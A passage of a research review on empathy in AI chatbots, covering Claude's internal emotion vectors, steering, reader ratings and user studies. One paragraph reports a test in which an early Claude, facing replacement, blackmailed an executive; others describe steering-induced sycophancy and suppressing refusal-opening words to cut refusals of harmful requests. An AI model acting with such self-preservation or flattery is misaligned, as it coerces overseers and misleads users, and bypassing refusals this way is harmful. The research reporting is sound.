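| Depleted Disengagement | 15 | bored, tired | – | – |
| Vigilant Suspicion | 3 | paranoid, suspicious | – | – |
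| Hostile Anger | 25 | resentful, stubborn | – | angry, annoyed, furious |
| Fear and Overwhelm | 41 | amazed, puzzled | surprised | afraid, anxious, disgusted, embarrassed, terrified |
| Despair and Shame | 32 | heartbroken, infatuated | – | ashamed, guilty, jealous, lonely, nostalgic, sad |

Most labels cluster with others of the same polarity. The clear exceptions are "surprised", which lies among mostly unpleasant emotions, and "sentimental", which lies among pleasant ones. MIME's classification of both had already looked doubtful. "Proud" is in a mixed cluster with "triumphant" and "vindictive", which suits gloating better than a parent's pride at a graduation.

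The clusters also separate anger, fear and sadness, which MIME puts in one group. This matters because angry users and sad users usually want different replies.

When Hollowell reran the clustering on Gemma from different random starting points, about a third of the assignments changed, so the placement of any single word means little. The families were recognisable each time, but the boundaries between them were not sharp. MIME's fixed lists make emotions seem more sharply divided than they are.

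### The user's emotion and the coming reply

MIME's rule starts from the user's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether Claude's emotion vectors also follow the user's emotion, with eight messages they wrote so that the tone differed from that of a sensible answer. In one, the user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure they are nothing. In another, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended.

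The researchers measured the vectors at the end of the user's message and again at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last symbol before the reply. Values at the colon correlated at 0.87 with those during the reply, compared with 0.59 for values at the end of the user's message. So by the time Claude starts to write, the vectors mostly reflect the emotional tone of the coming reply. The "loving" vector rose between the two points for all eight messages, whatever the user's mood. Claude told the person with chest pains that it needed to be direct and that pain lasting weeks required proper attention. The test was small, but the messages were well chosen because mirroring the user's emotion would have been the wrong response to several of them.

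Claude also represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other party's. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a person and an AI were each randomly assigned an emotion, then computed separate vectors for the emotions of the current speaker and the other party. The two vectors for the same emotion were almost at right angles, meaning they had little in common. The vectors worked the same way when the speakers had generic names instead of "Human" and "Assistant". Zhao and colleagues built a separation between self and other into EmpSOA by hand, while Claude seems to have learned something like it from text.

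Researchers can see the difference when they add one of these vectors to the model's activations, a technique called steering. The user's message was "Hi, Claude." With the vector for a frightened speaker, Claude replied that it didn't know what to do and needed help. With the vector for a frightened other party, it replied, "You're safe." The steered replies were rather garbled, but the first was close to mimicry and the second was an attempt at comfort.

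Sofroniew and colleagues compared the two sets of vectors and found almost no relationship between how pleasant one speaker's emotion was and how pleasant the other's was (r = 0.07). If Claude had learned a rule like MIME's, pleasant emotions in one speaker should go with pleasant emotions in the other. The closest match to an angry partner was feeling sorry or guilty, which has the same polarity as anger but hardly imitates it. The matches for a frightened partner included "valiant" as well as "afraid". A nervous partner was matched with impatience and irritation, which would be a poor response from a chatbot.

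The two speakers' arousal did correlate, but negatively (r = −0.47), which is the opposite of mimicry. When one speaker's arousal was high, the other's tended to be lower, as when someone speaks quietly to a person who is shouting. These relationships are between vectors from invented dialogues, so they may partly reflect how Claude writes fiction. But they don't support the idea that a capable model needs to match polarity, and they suggest that adjusting intensity may matter more.

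The vectors are not evidence that Claude feels anything, because the same "desperate" vector is active for a character in a story, a user facing eviction and the assistant itself. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and they found no persistent emotional state belonging to a particular character. They use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble the effects of emotion, and leave open whether any experience accompanies them.

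### What happens when researchers strengthen an emotion

A representation could be present in a network without affecting its behaviour, so researchers use steering to test whether it has an effect. Sofroniew and colleagues applied steering to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Strengthening the representations of "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, while weakening them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

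One test user believed their paintings predicted the future and was scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely disagreed. It explained how people remember coincidences and forget misses, suggested sealing a dated painting with a witness, and recommended talking to someone about the anxiety. With "loving" strengthened, it called the paintings "a profound gift" and told the user to paint joy and healing instead. With "loving" weakened, it made much the same points as the unsteered reply, but more bluntly.

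The second reply is the most affectionate of the three and the worst for the user, but a rater who looked only for warmth might well prefer it. The ordinary reply shows that a model can correct a false belief and still acknowledge the fear behind it, so a kind reply need not be sycophantic. Steering is also crude. Unlike training a model to sound warm, it changes the model only while it runs, and it can push the activations beyond their usual range.

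An emotion's polarity alone doesn't predict how steering with it will change a model's behavior. In a fictional test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that a company planned to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Strengthening the model's representation of "desperate" raised this to 72%, and strengthening "calm" lowered it to zero. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, even though the two emotions have opposite polarity.

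Sun and colleagues steered Llama along the two axes instead of with separate emotions. They measured sycophancy by how often the model chose the same answer as the user on multiple-choice opinion questions. On political questions, the rate was 78% without steering. Raising arousal increased it to 84%, and lowering arousal by the same amount reduced it to 61%. Polarity had less regular effects. For example, steering the model in either direction along that axis reduced agreement on questions about language technology.

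The two studies appear to disagree about calm. Calm is a low-arousal emotion, so based on Sun and colleagues' results, more of it should have made Claude less sycophantic. But calm is also pleasant, which may have outweighed the low arousal. The tasks were also very different, since one involved choosing option A or B and the other involved answering a frightened painter.

Sun and colleagues propose that such steering works by changing how a reply begins. Words that often begin a refusal, such as "can't", lie in a more negative, lower-arousal region than words that begin compliance, such as "Here". Moving the activations along an emotional axis therefore makes some opening words more likely than others, and the rest of the reply follows from the opening. When they stopped the model from updating its scores for 21 such words, its refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5% to 26%, even without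 steering. Freezing 21 random words had no effect. They tested this explanation on refusals, not on sycophancy, but it is a reason not to assume that every effect of an "emotion" vector is the effect of a mood.

### Whether the models mirror a user's mood

Emotion can also be studied in a model's replies, which users see, unlike its internal vectors. In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave four models about 23,000 posts on climate change from Twitter and Reddit, each as an ordinary message without instructions. The models, all now old, were Gemma 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. A classifier labelled the emotion in each post and reply. Replies to angry, disgusted, fearful or sad posts tended to be neutral or even positive, and all four models' replies were less emotionally intense than the posts.

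The models moderated emotion even when asked to continue a post as its author, a task that called for keeping the emotion. Gemma 2's continuations were angry for only 34% of the angry posts and fearful for 38% of the fearful ones. The lack of mirroring in its replies may therefore come partly from a general tendency to write calmly rather than from what the other person needs. The classifier also can't distinguish a calm reply that takes someone's anger seriously from one that ignores it.

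Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly*, reports a similar "rebound" in GPT-4, which gave negative answers to only 11.5% of negatively worded questions. This is weak evidence about mood because the negative wording was mostly scepticism, such as calling it dubious that coffee improves concentration, and GPT-4 rated its own answers for whether they took an affirmative or negative position. Neutral questions also drew negative answers 11.5% of the time, so the negative wording made no difference on this measure.

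General assistants thus seem to dampen negative emotion more than they mirror it, although companion chatbots mirror and amplify what users express, according to *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025). Training probably accounts for some of the difference. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after its training as an assistant and found that the training strengthened vectors such as "reflective" and "gloomy" and weakened "exuberant" and "spiteful". When a user called Claude basically perfect, the "happy" and "excited" vectors were less active after training. The shift was much the same on neutral questions (r = 0.90), so the training seems to have lowered the model's emotional intensity in general instead of teaching it a specific response to flattery.

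In another test message, a user said they had stopped talking to most people because only Claude really listened, and asked it not to object. Before the training, Claude said it was honoured by the user's trust, then gently raised a concern about isolation. After the training, it opened with the concern and called the isolation a warning sign. The earlier reply fits the user's mood better, but the later one takes more account of the family and friends the user was giving up.

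## Experiments in which readers rate replies for empathy and appropriateness

One reader might find Claude's warning about isolation cold, while another might find it caring. Researchers can judge such a reply by readers' impressions, by expert assessment, or by whether it helps the person who receives it. These standards can conflict. For example, a lonely user might love a reply that an expert would rate poorly and that makes the user less likely to phone a friend. Most of the evidence on empathetic chatbots consists of readers' impressions, often from people who never had the problem the reply addresses.

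### How researchers define and measure empathy

In their 2022 survey of natural language processing, Lahnala and colleagues classified 48 papers by how they defined and measured empathy, and found that 28 lacked a clear definition. Eight of these did not describe empathy at all, ten left readers to infer a meaning from the task, and ten gave descriptions that were vague or confused empathy with something else, such as sympathy.

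The measurements were no more precise. Thirty papers used a single label or rating for empathy, which in 19 of them covered only emotional empathy. Just eight papers used several questions that covered both emotional and cognitive empathy. Even researchers who defined empathy carefully often measured only its emotional side.

When raters give a single score for empathy, each has to decide what empathy means. A rater who thinks it means sharing a feeling would favour Ruth's "I feel sick just reading this", and one who thinks it means trying to understand would favour Maya's "What happened?" If each gives 5 to the reply they favour and 3 to the other, both replies average 4, and the averages don't show that the raters disagreed.

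In their later study, Lahnala and colleagues tested whether definitions of empathy matter in practice. They took 18 prediction tasks related to empathy, trained a language model on one task, and measured how much this helped or harmed its performance on another. The best predictors of the effect, ahead of the amount of data, were how detailed the first task's definition of empathy was and how closely its labels matched that definition. This is consistent with vague ratings of "empathy" measuring different things in different datasets.

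### Rating both qualities at once

In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) asked readers about the empathy and appropriateness of replies to 15 Reddit posts about parenting, relationships and work. A research assistant trained in psychology answered each post in 100 to 150 words, trying to help the person feel better. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral, all now old models, answered the same posts with instructions to be appropriate and empathic. GPT-4 also wrote versions meant to show very high and very low empathic accuracy.

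The 193 raters did not know who or what had written each reply. They saw all six replies to a post, one after another, and rated each from 1 to 5 for how appropriate and how empathic it was.

| Author of the reply | Average empathy rating |
|---|---|
| Research assistant | 3.41 |
| Mistral | 3.70 |
| Llama 2 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4, "high" version | 4.14 |
| GPT-4, "low" version | 2.21 |

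The difference between GPT-4's ordinary and "high" replies was not statistically significant, so its ordinary replies may already have been about as empathic as it could make them. Lee and colleagues report "the same pattern of results" for appropriateness as for empathy. The research assistant's replies averaged 3.99 for appropriateness, but the paper doesn't give the models' averages.

The assistant's replies scored 0.58 higher for appropriateness than for empathy, so raters did not treat the two words as synonyms. But the experiment can't show how far the two qualities depend on each other, because the same person rated both, one straight after the other. Suppose that a reader's ratings of empathy (E) and appropriateness (A) are

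E = e + h

A = a + h

where e and a are the reader's opinions of the two specific qualities, and h is how much the reader likes the reply in general. If e, a and h are unrelated but vary equally, the correlation between the ratings is

Var(h) / (Var(h) + Var(e)) = 0.5

even though the two qualities have nothing to do with each other. Lee and colleagues don't report the correlation they found, and a high one would be hard to interpret for this reason. Having different people rate each quality would help, because one reader's personal liking for a reply could no longer raise both scores.

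A bigger problem is that none of the six kinds of reply was meant to combine warmth with bad advice, or coldness with good advice. For example, one post came from a young woman who wanted an appropriate way to support an older colleague, her "work mom", who was heartbroken after a break-up. She wondered about giving a gift or taking on some of the colleague's work. GPT-4's "low" reply said that the colleague would get over it and advised the woman not to get too involved, which is both colder than the other replies and worse advice for someone who wants to help.

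A clearer test would vary empathy and appropriateness independently. A cold but suitable reply might be "Take her to lunch. Don't bring up the break-up." A warm but unsuitable one might praise the young woman's kindness and suggest inviting the former boyfriend along as a surprise. Claude's affectionate reply to the frightened painter, which called the paintings "a profound gift", would also have been a good test. High marks for empathy and low marks for appropriateness on the warm but unsuitable replies would show that raters can separate the two.

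Of the replies that Lee and colleagues print, the research assistant's answers the young woman's question most specifically, suggesting a meal and a film. GPT-4's "high" reply praises her concern and recommends "a heartfelt gesture" without naming one. This is only one post, but it shows how a reply can sound more empathic while giving less specific advice.

The human replies that the models outscored also came from a single writer, whose empathy ratings varied much more from post to post than GPT-4's did. Length may have contributed to the models' lead too. In a second study, with 202 raters and 120 posts but no human replies, the models had a limit of 150 words, but Llama 2 averaged 219 and GPT-4 186. Mistral averaged 137 and again received the lowest empathy ratings. Apologies such as "really sorry" predicted higher ratings in that study, but Mistral apologised most, so an apology is evidently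 not enough to make a reply seem empathic.

### Where experts agree

Expert judgement is a useful check on readers' impressions only if the experts agree with one another. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, tested this with 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. They compared three experts, crowd workers and language models on 21 questions from four existing or new question sets, with 50 conversations per set. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

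The median across the 21 questions was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but the paper's values for the individual questions have a median of 0.33.) The values differ widely between questions. The table shows some of these differences, and its first column of figures gives the middle value of the three pairs of experts.

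| Question about the reply | Expert and expert | Experts and crowd | Experts and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it explore the person's experiences and feelings? | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Does it encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Does it give unsolicited advice? | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Does it show understanding of the person's feelings? | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Is it appropriate and on-topic? | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
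| Does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Does it communicate an understanding of the experience? | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

Experts agree most about things they can point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agree less about whether a reply shows understanding, which is central to cognitive empathy. Gemini's ratings match the experts' well on many criteria but poorly on whether a reply dismisses someone's emotions. A company that used Gemini to screen a chatbot's replies could therefore count the questions in them fairly reliably but still miss many replies that belittle a user's distress.

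The questions about understanding feelings and about being appropriate and on-topic come from the set used with EmpatheticDialogues. That set also includes a question about fluency, so it covers the same three qualities as the ratings of MIME. The crowd agreed fairly well with the experts on appropriateness (0.56) but hardly at all on empathy (0.15), which gives some reason to trust a crowd more on appropriateness than on empathy. However, one question covers both appropriateness and staying on-topic, and a reply can be on-topic and still hurt someone.

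Each expert's ratings of empathy, relevance and fluency also overlapped heavily. Kumar and colleagues measured this with the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in one rating that the other ratings predict. The factor was above 10 for all three questions, so more than 90% of the variation in each rating was predictable from the other two. Yet the experts agreed only moderately with one another. A likely explanation is that each expert formed an overall opinion of a reply and gave it three similar scores. If trained experts do this, Lee and colleagues' raters probably did it too. Good replies may also tend to be good in several ways at once, which would produce some of the same overlap.

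Crowd workers were more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, a supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowd worker agreed, but others thought it validated the person's emotions, showed understanding or encouraged the person to say more. Crowd workers may give credit for good intentions rather than judging the words, as the experts do.

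The experts' stricter ratings did not match those of the people who had asked for support. For the six questions where Kumar and colleagues had the support seekers' own ratings, the crowd's agreement with the support seekers was low (0.33) and the experts' was even lower (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that both the crowd and the support seekers may have been too polite to give low marks. That alone would raise their agreement, because weighted kappa depends on how close the scores are. But an expert with a list of criteria could also overlook something that mattered to the person. For example, someone who wanted advice might be grateful for a suggestion that the experts count as a fault.

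### What happens when readers think an AI wrote the reply

Readers' impressions also depend on who they think wrote the reply. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) tested the effects of the actual author and the supposed author separately. People described a difficult situation and received a reply from either a person or the chatbot Bing Chat, with a label that truly or falsely identified the source. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. With truthful labels, the two effects roughly cancelled out, according to a summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025).

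In a follow-up by Yin and colleagues, outside raters found that the chatbot concentrated on emotional support and gave fewer practical suggestions than people did. Holding back advice may help someone feel heard, but it would have been less useful to the young woman who asked how to support her colleague.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, in which AI wrote all the replies and only the labels varied. When participants thought a human had written a reply, they found it more empathic and supportive and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions. Their ratings fell if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI, even though the researchers had not suggested this. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* similarly found that readers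 considered medical advice less empathic and less reliable when it was labelled "AI" or "human + AI" rather than "human", though no harder to understand. The differences were modest, at just over a quarter of a standard deviation.

Labels saying who wrote a reply can affect its rating less than the writing does. Ovsyannikova and colleagues had outside readers rate replies to ten short accounts of good and bad experiences. Some replies were by GPT-4, and the others were first by people selected for their compassionate writing and later by trained volunteers on a crisis helpline. On a compassion scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4's unlabeled replies scored 0.65 points higher than the selected writers' and 0.83 points higher than the helpline volunteers'. Truthful labels reduced these leads to 0.27 and 0.38.

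Readers also chose which reply better addressed the experience, which is closer to judging appropriateness. They chose GPT-4's reply over the helpline volunteers' 74% of the time without labels and 62% of the time with them. The volunteers normally help people by telephone, so a written test may understate their ability, and none of the readers were rating a reply to their own problem.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, reported less evidence of a penalty for AI. They used advice to a friend facing a break-up, choosing the 50 texts by people and the 50 by GPT-4 that earlier readers had found most human. In two experiments, with 641 and 500 participants after exclusions, they varied the authorship labels independently of the real authors. Participants rated how satisfied they would be with the advice and answered one question about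 each of three kinds of empathy.

| Rating (1 to 5), second experiment | GPT-4's advice | People's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the advice | 4.05 | 3.46 |
| Author detects the friend's emotional state | 4.17 | 3.50 |
| Author seems motivated to engage empathetically | 4.28 | 3.93 |

GPT-4 had no significant advantage on the remaining question, which asked whether the author seemed to experience similar emotions or situations. This question is closest to MIME's idea of matching the user's emotion. GPT-4 therefore led because it seemed to understand and care, and readers did not need to believe it shared the friend's feelings.

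Festor and colleagues conclude that the penalty for AI is limited, but their results give more evidence of a penalty than that conclusion suggests. The label had no significant effect in the first experiment, but the researchers excluded 288 of the original 931 participants because they could not recall the instructions about who had written the advice. In the second experiment, which repeated the label on every page, advice with the AI label scored lower for satisfaction (3.60 against 3.91) and for shared emotion (3.08 against 3.41). The label's effects on the other two questions had p-values of 0.04 and 0.012, above the researchers' strict threshold of 0.01 but below the usual 0.05.

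Labelling a reply as written by a human or a chatbot can affect whether it seems appropriate, because some sentences are suitable only if they come from a human. "I feel sick just reading this" is reasonable from a person, who may really feel sick. When the chatbot MIME claimed to have been to a user's holiday beach, the claim was false because MIME had never been there. Rubin and colleagues found that the label effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared emotion and care. Readers who give these replies lower ratings after learning that a chatbot wrote them may be prejudiced against AI, but they may also be correcting a mistaken belief about the author.

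### Choosing a human despite the ratings

In most of these experiments, researchers decided whose reply a participant would see. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose for themselves. In the first three studies, people imagined themselves in several situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. They picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI", read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it. In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each, and the researchers obtained new replies to as many as two of them.

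| Study | Participants | Writers of the human replies | Human chosen (%) | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | student research assistants | 57.1 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | student research assistants | 57.8 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 | selected writers and crisis responders | 62.1 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 | online workers | 58.4 | 0.26 |

The leads are in empathy alone, except in the first study, where the figure combines empathy with comfort and similar qualities. People also felt more heard by the AI in the three studies that measured this. Wenger and colleagues call the pattern the "AI empathy choice paradox".

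The preference for humans is consistent but not strong. About a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose AI more than half the time. The AI's lead shrank from 0.83 to 0.18 when better writers supplied the human replies, so the large leads in the first two studies partly reflect how the student assistants wrote.

Participants rated only the replies they had chosen. Someone who always picked the human deck never rated an AI reply, and someone who picked AI for a particular situation may have expected it to do well there. In the fourth study, 119 of the 140 people who returned to read their replies could compare the two sources. It is unknown what the other 21 would have thought of the source they avoided.

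Ratings may not capture everything people want from a reply. Anat Perry, a psychologist and one of Rubin's co-authors, argues that empathy matters partly because it takes effort from the other person. Wenger and colleagues tested part of this idea by asking participants how much effort had gone into each reply. Replies that seemed to have taken more effort were also rated as more empathic, as Perry's argument would predict, but participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have been judging how much work a person would have needed to write the same text.

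The AI had no reliable advantage over good human writers in how authentic the reply felt or how connected participants felt to its author. These ratings may be better clues to why people chose humans. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron suggests that people might accept less skilful empathy from a best friend because the friend knows them and has chosen to be with them. The experiments can't test this because the human writers were all strangers. In the first three studies, the human replies had also been written beforehand, so choosing "HUMAN" did not mean that anyone would read about the participant's situation.

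People in Rubin and colleagues' studies also consistently chose human interaction when they wanted emotional engagement. Some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from AI, according to *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), a release from BFHU, a British charity that supports the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of recent experiments, reports the same preference. In the Penn State interview, Wenger points out that the choice between a human and AI may be artificial, since AI could be most valuable when no human is available.

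### Whether the reply helps

Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, come closer to measuring benefit than ratings do, since someone can admire a reply, or prefer its author, without being any better off. Their six studies, with 3,341 participants, examined support after minor unpleasant experiences, such as a rude remark. The first three measured well-being after the support. In two of these, participants took part in simulations and believed that the support came from either AI or a person. In the third, they discussed real experiences with an AI or a human. People reported better well-being after AI support, which the researchers attribute to less fear of being judged.

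This result seems to conflict with Rubin and colleagues' finding that people felt better when they attributed a reply to a human. Both results could be right if believing that a reply comes from AI makes people feel less cared for but also less afraid of disapproval. A person snubbed at work may feel embarrassed and value the lack of judgement, while a grieving person may miss feeling cared for. Researchers could test this by giving people with embarrassing and unembarrassing problems the same reply, labelled as coming from either a human or AI.

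The other three studies examined how effective the support seemed. Participants expected little empathy from AI, so its replies surpassed their expectations more than human supporters' did, which made its support seem more effective. Some of the praise for chatbots may therefore reflect low expectations. If so, ratings could fall as people get used to fluent, sympathetic replies, even if the replies stay the same.

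Telling someone about a problem may also help regardless of the reply. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite an experiment in which people benefited from a 25-minute conversation about their emotions whether they believed their partner was a person or an AI. To measure how much the reply contributes, researchers would need a comparison group who wrote about their problem and received no reply.

Raveendhran and Foulk measured well-being by asking people how they felt immediately after the conversation. Feeling better right away is a real benefit if the trouble was a passing insult, but it is a weak measure of whether a reply helped with a lasting problem. A soothing reply might make someone less likely to talk to the colleague who insulted them, while a blunter one might prompt a conversation that ends the dispute. To find out, researchers would need to assign replies at random and ask the recipients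 weeks later what they had done.

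## SENSE-7: what users call empathy in their own conversations

*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) asked people to rate chatbot replies in their own conversations, because outside readers can only guess what the writer of a message wanted from a reply. The participants were employees of a large technology company who used an assigned chatbot over about four weeks whenever they wanted help. Each had to hold at least five conversations and received $50 to $100, depending on how many they completed. Of the 151 people who began, 109 finished, and their 695 conversations contain 6,997 turns. About 44% of the conversations were information tasks, such as writing or learning a skill, 30% concerned personal issues and 26% problems at work.

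The chatbots ran on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, and one version of GPT-4 had extra instructions to be empathic. Participants didn't know which version they had.

Before each conversation, participants chose a topic and stated how much empathy they wanted, from 1 (minimal) to 3 (high). Afterwards they rated each of the chatbot's replies from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), overall and in seven categories, or marked empathy as not relevant. They then rated the conversation as a whole.

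### The seven categories

Suh and colleagues took the categories from psychologists' definitions and scales of empathy, but reworded them to describe what a user can observe.

| Category | What the chatbot demonstrates | A failure that a participant reported |
|---|---|---|
| Affective understanding | It recognises the user's feelings | A user overwhelmed by seven suggestions got an apology and three more |
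| Cognitive understanding | It grasps the user's goals and point of view | A user who wanted a detailed plan for getting fit got general tips |
| Response appropriateness | It adapts to the user, including when to give advice | A user upset about a boss got solutions straight away |
| Prosocial expression | It shows concern and a wish to help | A user heartbroken over suing a sister got a reply that it couldn't help |
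| Interest | It shows curiosity about the user's experiences | A user in conflict with a friend got five general solutions |
| Contextual understanding | It takes the user's circumstances into account | A user who felt sad and possibly depressed got generic suggestions |
| Relational continuity | It remembers and uses earlier details | A user who asked for a short introduction got five paragraphs, twice |

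None of the categories requires the chatbot to share or imitate the user's emotion. One participant felt understood because the chatbot warned that its examples were simplified and left out some cases. When participants ranked the categories by importance, they put cognitive understanding first 54 times, response appropriateness 37 times and affective understanding 36 times.

Response appropriateness is part of empathy on this scale. It covers whether the chatbot adapts to the user and gives advice at a good moment, but not whether the advice is correct.

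The seven ratings were also closely related. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of ratings rise and fall together and has a maximum of 1, was 0.94 for whole conversations and 0.96 for single replies. The categories may all reflect one underlying quality, or an overall opinion of each reply may have influenced all seven ratings, as it probably did for Kumar and colleagues' experts. Participants did sometimes distinguish between the categories. Of the 2,324 replies for which all seven were relevant, 8.4% were rated poor in one category and good in another.

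### What one poor reply does to a conversation

Participants considered empathy relevant to only 45.9% of turns. They were mostly satisfied, with an average rating that rounded to "good" or "very good" in 604 of the 672 conversations that Suh and colleagues could anonymise and share. The participants were paid volunteers with favourable attitudes to AI, and the analysis leaves out the 42 people who stopped early, some perhaps because they disliked the chatbot.

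Conversations with at least one poor rating scored 0.66 points lower for empathy overall, after adjustment for topic, chatbot and user characteristics. By comparison, the empathic instructions raised GPT-4's score by 0.35. A typical conversation had about five replies where empathy was relevant, so rating one of them 2 instead of 4 would lower a simple average by 0.4. The actual drop was larger, which suggests that people remember a bad reply more than an ordinary one, though some of these conversations contained several bad replies.

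The finding is partly circular, because it uses a low empathy rating for a reply to explain a low empathy rating for the conversation. Participants also gave both ratings after the conversation had ended, so someone who left annoyed may have gone back and marked a reply down. Conversations with a poor reply were also longer (11.7 turns versus 9.5). Longer conversations offer more chances for a mistake, and users also spend extra turns correcting mistakes.

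Suh and colleagues don't report how the average rating changed from the first reply to the last, but the participants' comments provide some evidence. In a later study of those comments, *From Measurement to Expertise*, Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) found that users often noticed empathy in the early replies that faded later, and complained of repeated, similar responses. A sentence that validates someone's feelings may be welcome at first but sound mechanical when repeated. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, found a likely source of the repetition. After using a supportive tactic, language models used it again in the next reply 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 27% for human supporters.

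### When users wanted an answer

One participant ranked appropriateness above recognition of feelings because "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful". Others complained about unrequested advice, sometimes when they had asked only for facts. The person with the difficult boss said that the chatbot kept pushing one solution even after replies about feelings. But an anxious participant liked a reply that acknowledged the anxiety before giving practical advice. So participants objected more to the timing of advice than to advice itself.

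Expressions of feeling could also count against the chatbot. The user overwhelmed by suggestions rated the apology "poor" and called its empathy superficial because more suggestions followed. The chatbot told the user who was suing a sister "I'm really sorry to hear that you're feeling this way" and then refused to help. Suh and colleagues conclude that emotional statements that don't fit what the user wanted can backfire and make a chatbot seem insincere.

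Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 chatbot users in the United States for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. In the clearest example of a user who wanted a problem solved, one participant felt manipulated when a chatbot responded to his irritation but ignored the error that had caused it. Most participants wanted little empathy when they were looking up facts or working, and more when they were discussing something personal. One man had valued a chatbot's empathy after his father's death, but found it unwelcome when it resurfaced as he was trying to get a quick answer.

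These are individual accounts, and comments in SENSE-7 were optional. Neither study compared the same answer with and without an expression of feeling, so the accounts show that such expressions can lower perceived empathy, but not how often they do. The chatbot with empathic instructions got the highest ratings overall, but that doesn't rule this out, because its instructions also told it to ask clarifying questions and to get permission before giving advice. The average also covers all topics, so it could hide lower ratings in information tasks.

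Users' ratings may also miss some benefits. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a study of chatbots that coach people to exercise, concludes that users may struggle to tell levels of empathy apart and still benefit from more of it.

### Scoring the match between demand and supply

If the right amount of empathy depends on the user, a score for appropriateness should compare what a message calls for with what the reply provides. Juan, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Appropriateness of Empathy in AI*, propose such a score. They look for three features in both the message and the reply: emotional richness (such as feeling words and a soothing tone), perspective-taking, and contextual tailoring, which means specific details such as "your mom's surgery". The features in the message give the demand for empathy, and those in the reply give the supply. Then

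Appropriateness = 10 − |Demand − α · Supply|

where α is a number below 1. It is there because, according to Juan and colleagues, users find chatbots less empathetic than people even when the wording is comparable. One of their sources, *The Illusion of Empathy*, reports lower empathy ratings for chatbots than for human partners across 155 conversations, although users rated the quality of the chatbot conversations higher.

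Juan and colleagues don't give a value for α. Suppose it is 0.8, and a reply has a supply of 9. For a distressed user with a demand of 8, the score is

10 − |8 − 0.8 × 9| = 10 − 0.8 = 9.2

For a user who wants a fact and has a demand of 2, the same reply scores

10 − |2 − 0.8 × 9| = 10 − 5.2 = 4.8

This matches what users said in the interviews and in SENSE-7, and a plain empathy rating would not capture it. But the formula has several problems.

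It favours overstatement, especially when demand is high. The best supply is the demand divided by α, so a user with a demand of 8 should get a supply of 10. If 10 is the maximum, the most effusive reply possible scores best for any demand above 8. Juan and colleagues would presumably answer that this only makes up for users' scepticism. But Rubin and colleagues found that readers discounted AI replies mainly when those replies emphasised shared emotion and care. More of both could increase the discount, which a fixed α can't represent.

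The formula also treats empathy as one quantity, but even MIME's gate has no single value for how strongly it mimics. Suppose a user writes, "My mother had her hip replaced on Monday and takes warfarin. Can she have ibuprofen?" The user wants an answer about this patient and these drugs. The chatbot replies that this must be overwhelming and that anyone would worry, but never mentions the drugs. The table gives invented values for both what the user wants and what the reply provides. Juan and colleagues don't specify how to combine the three features, so this example uses their average.

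| Feature | Demand | Supply | Score for this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional richness | 1 | 9 | 3.8 |
| Perspective-taking | 2 | 5 | 8.0 |
| Contextual tailoring | 9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

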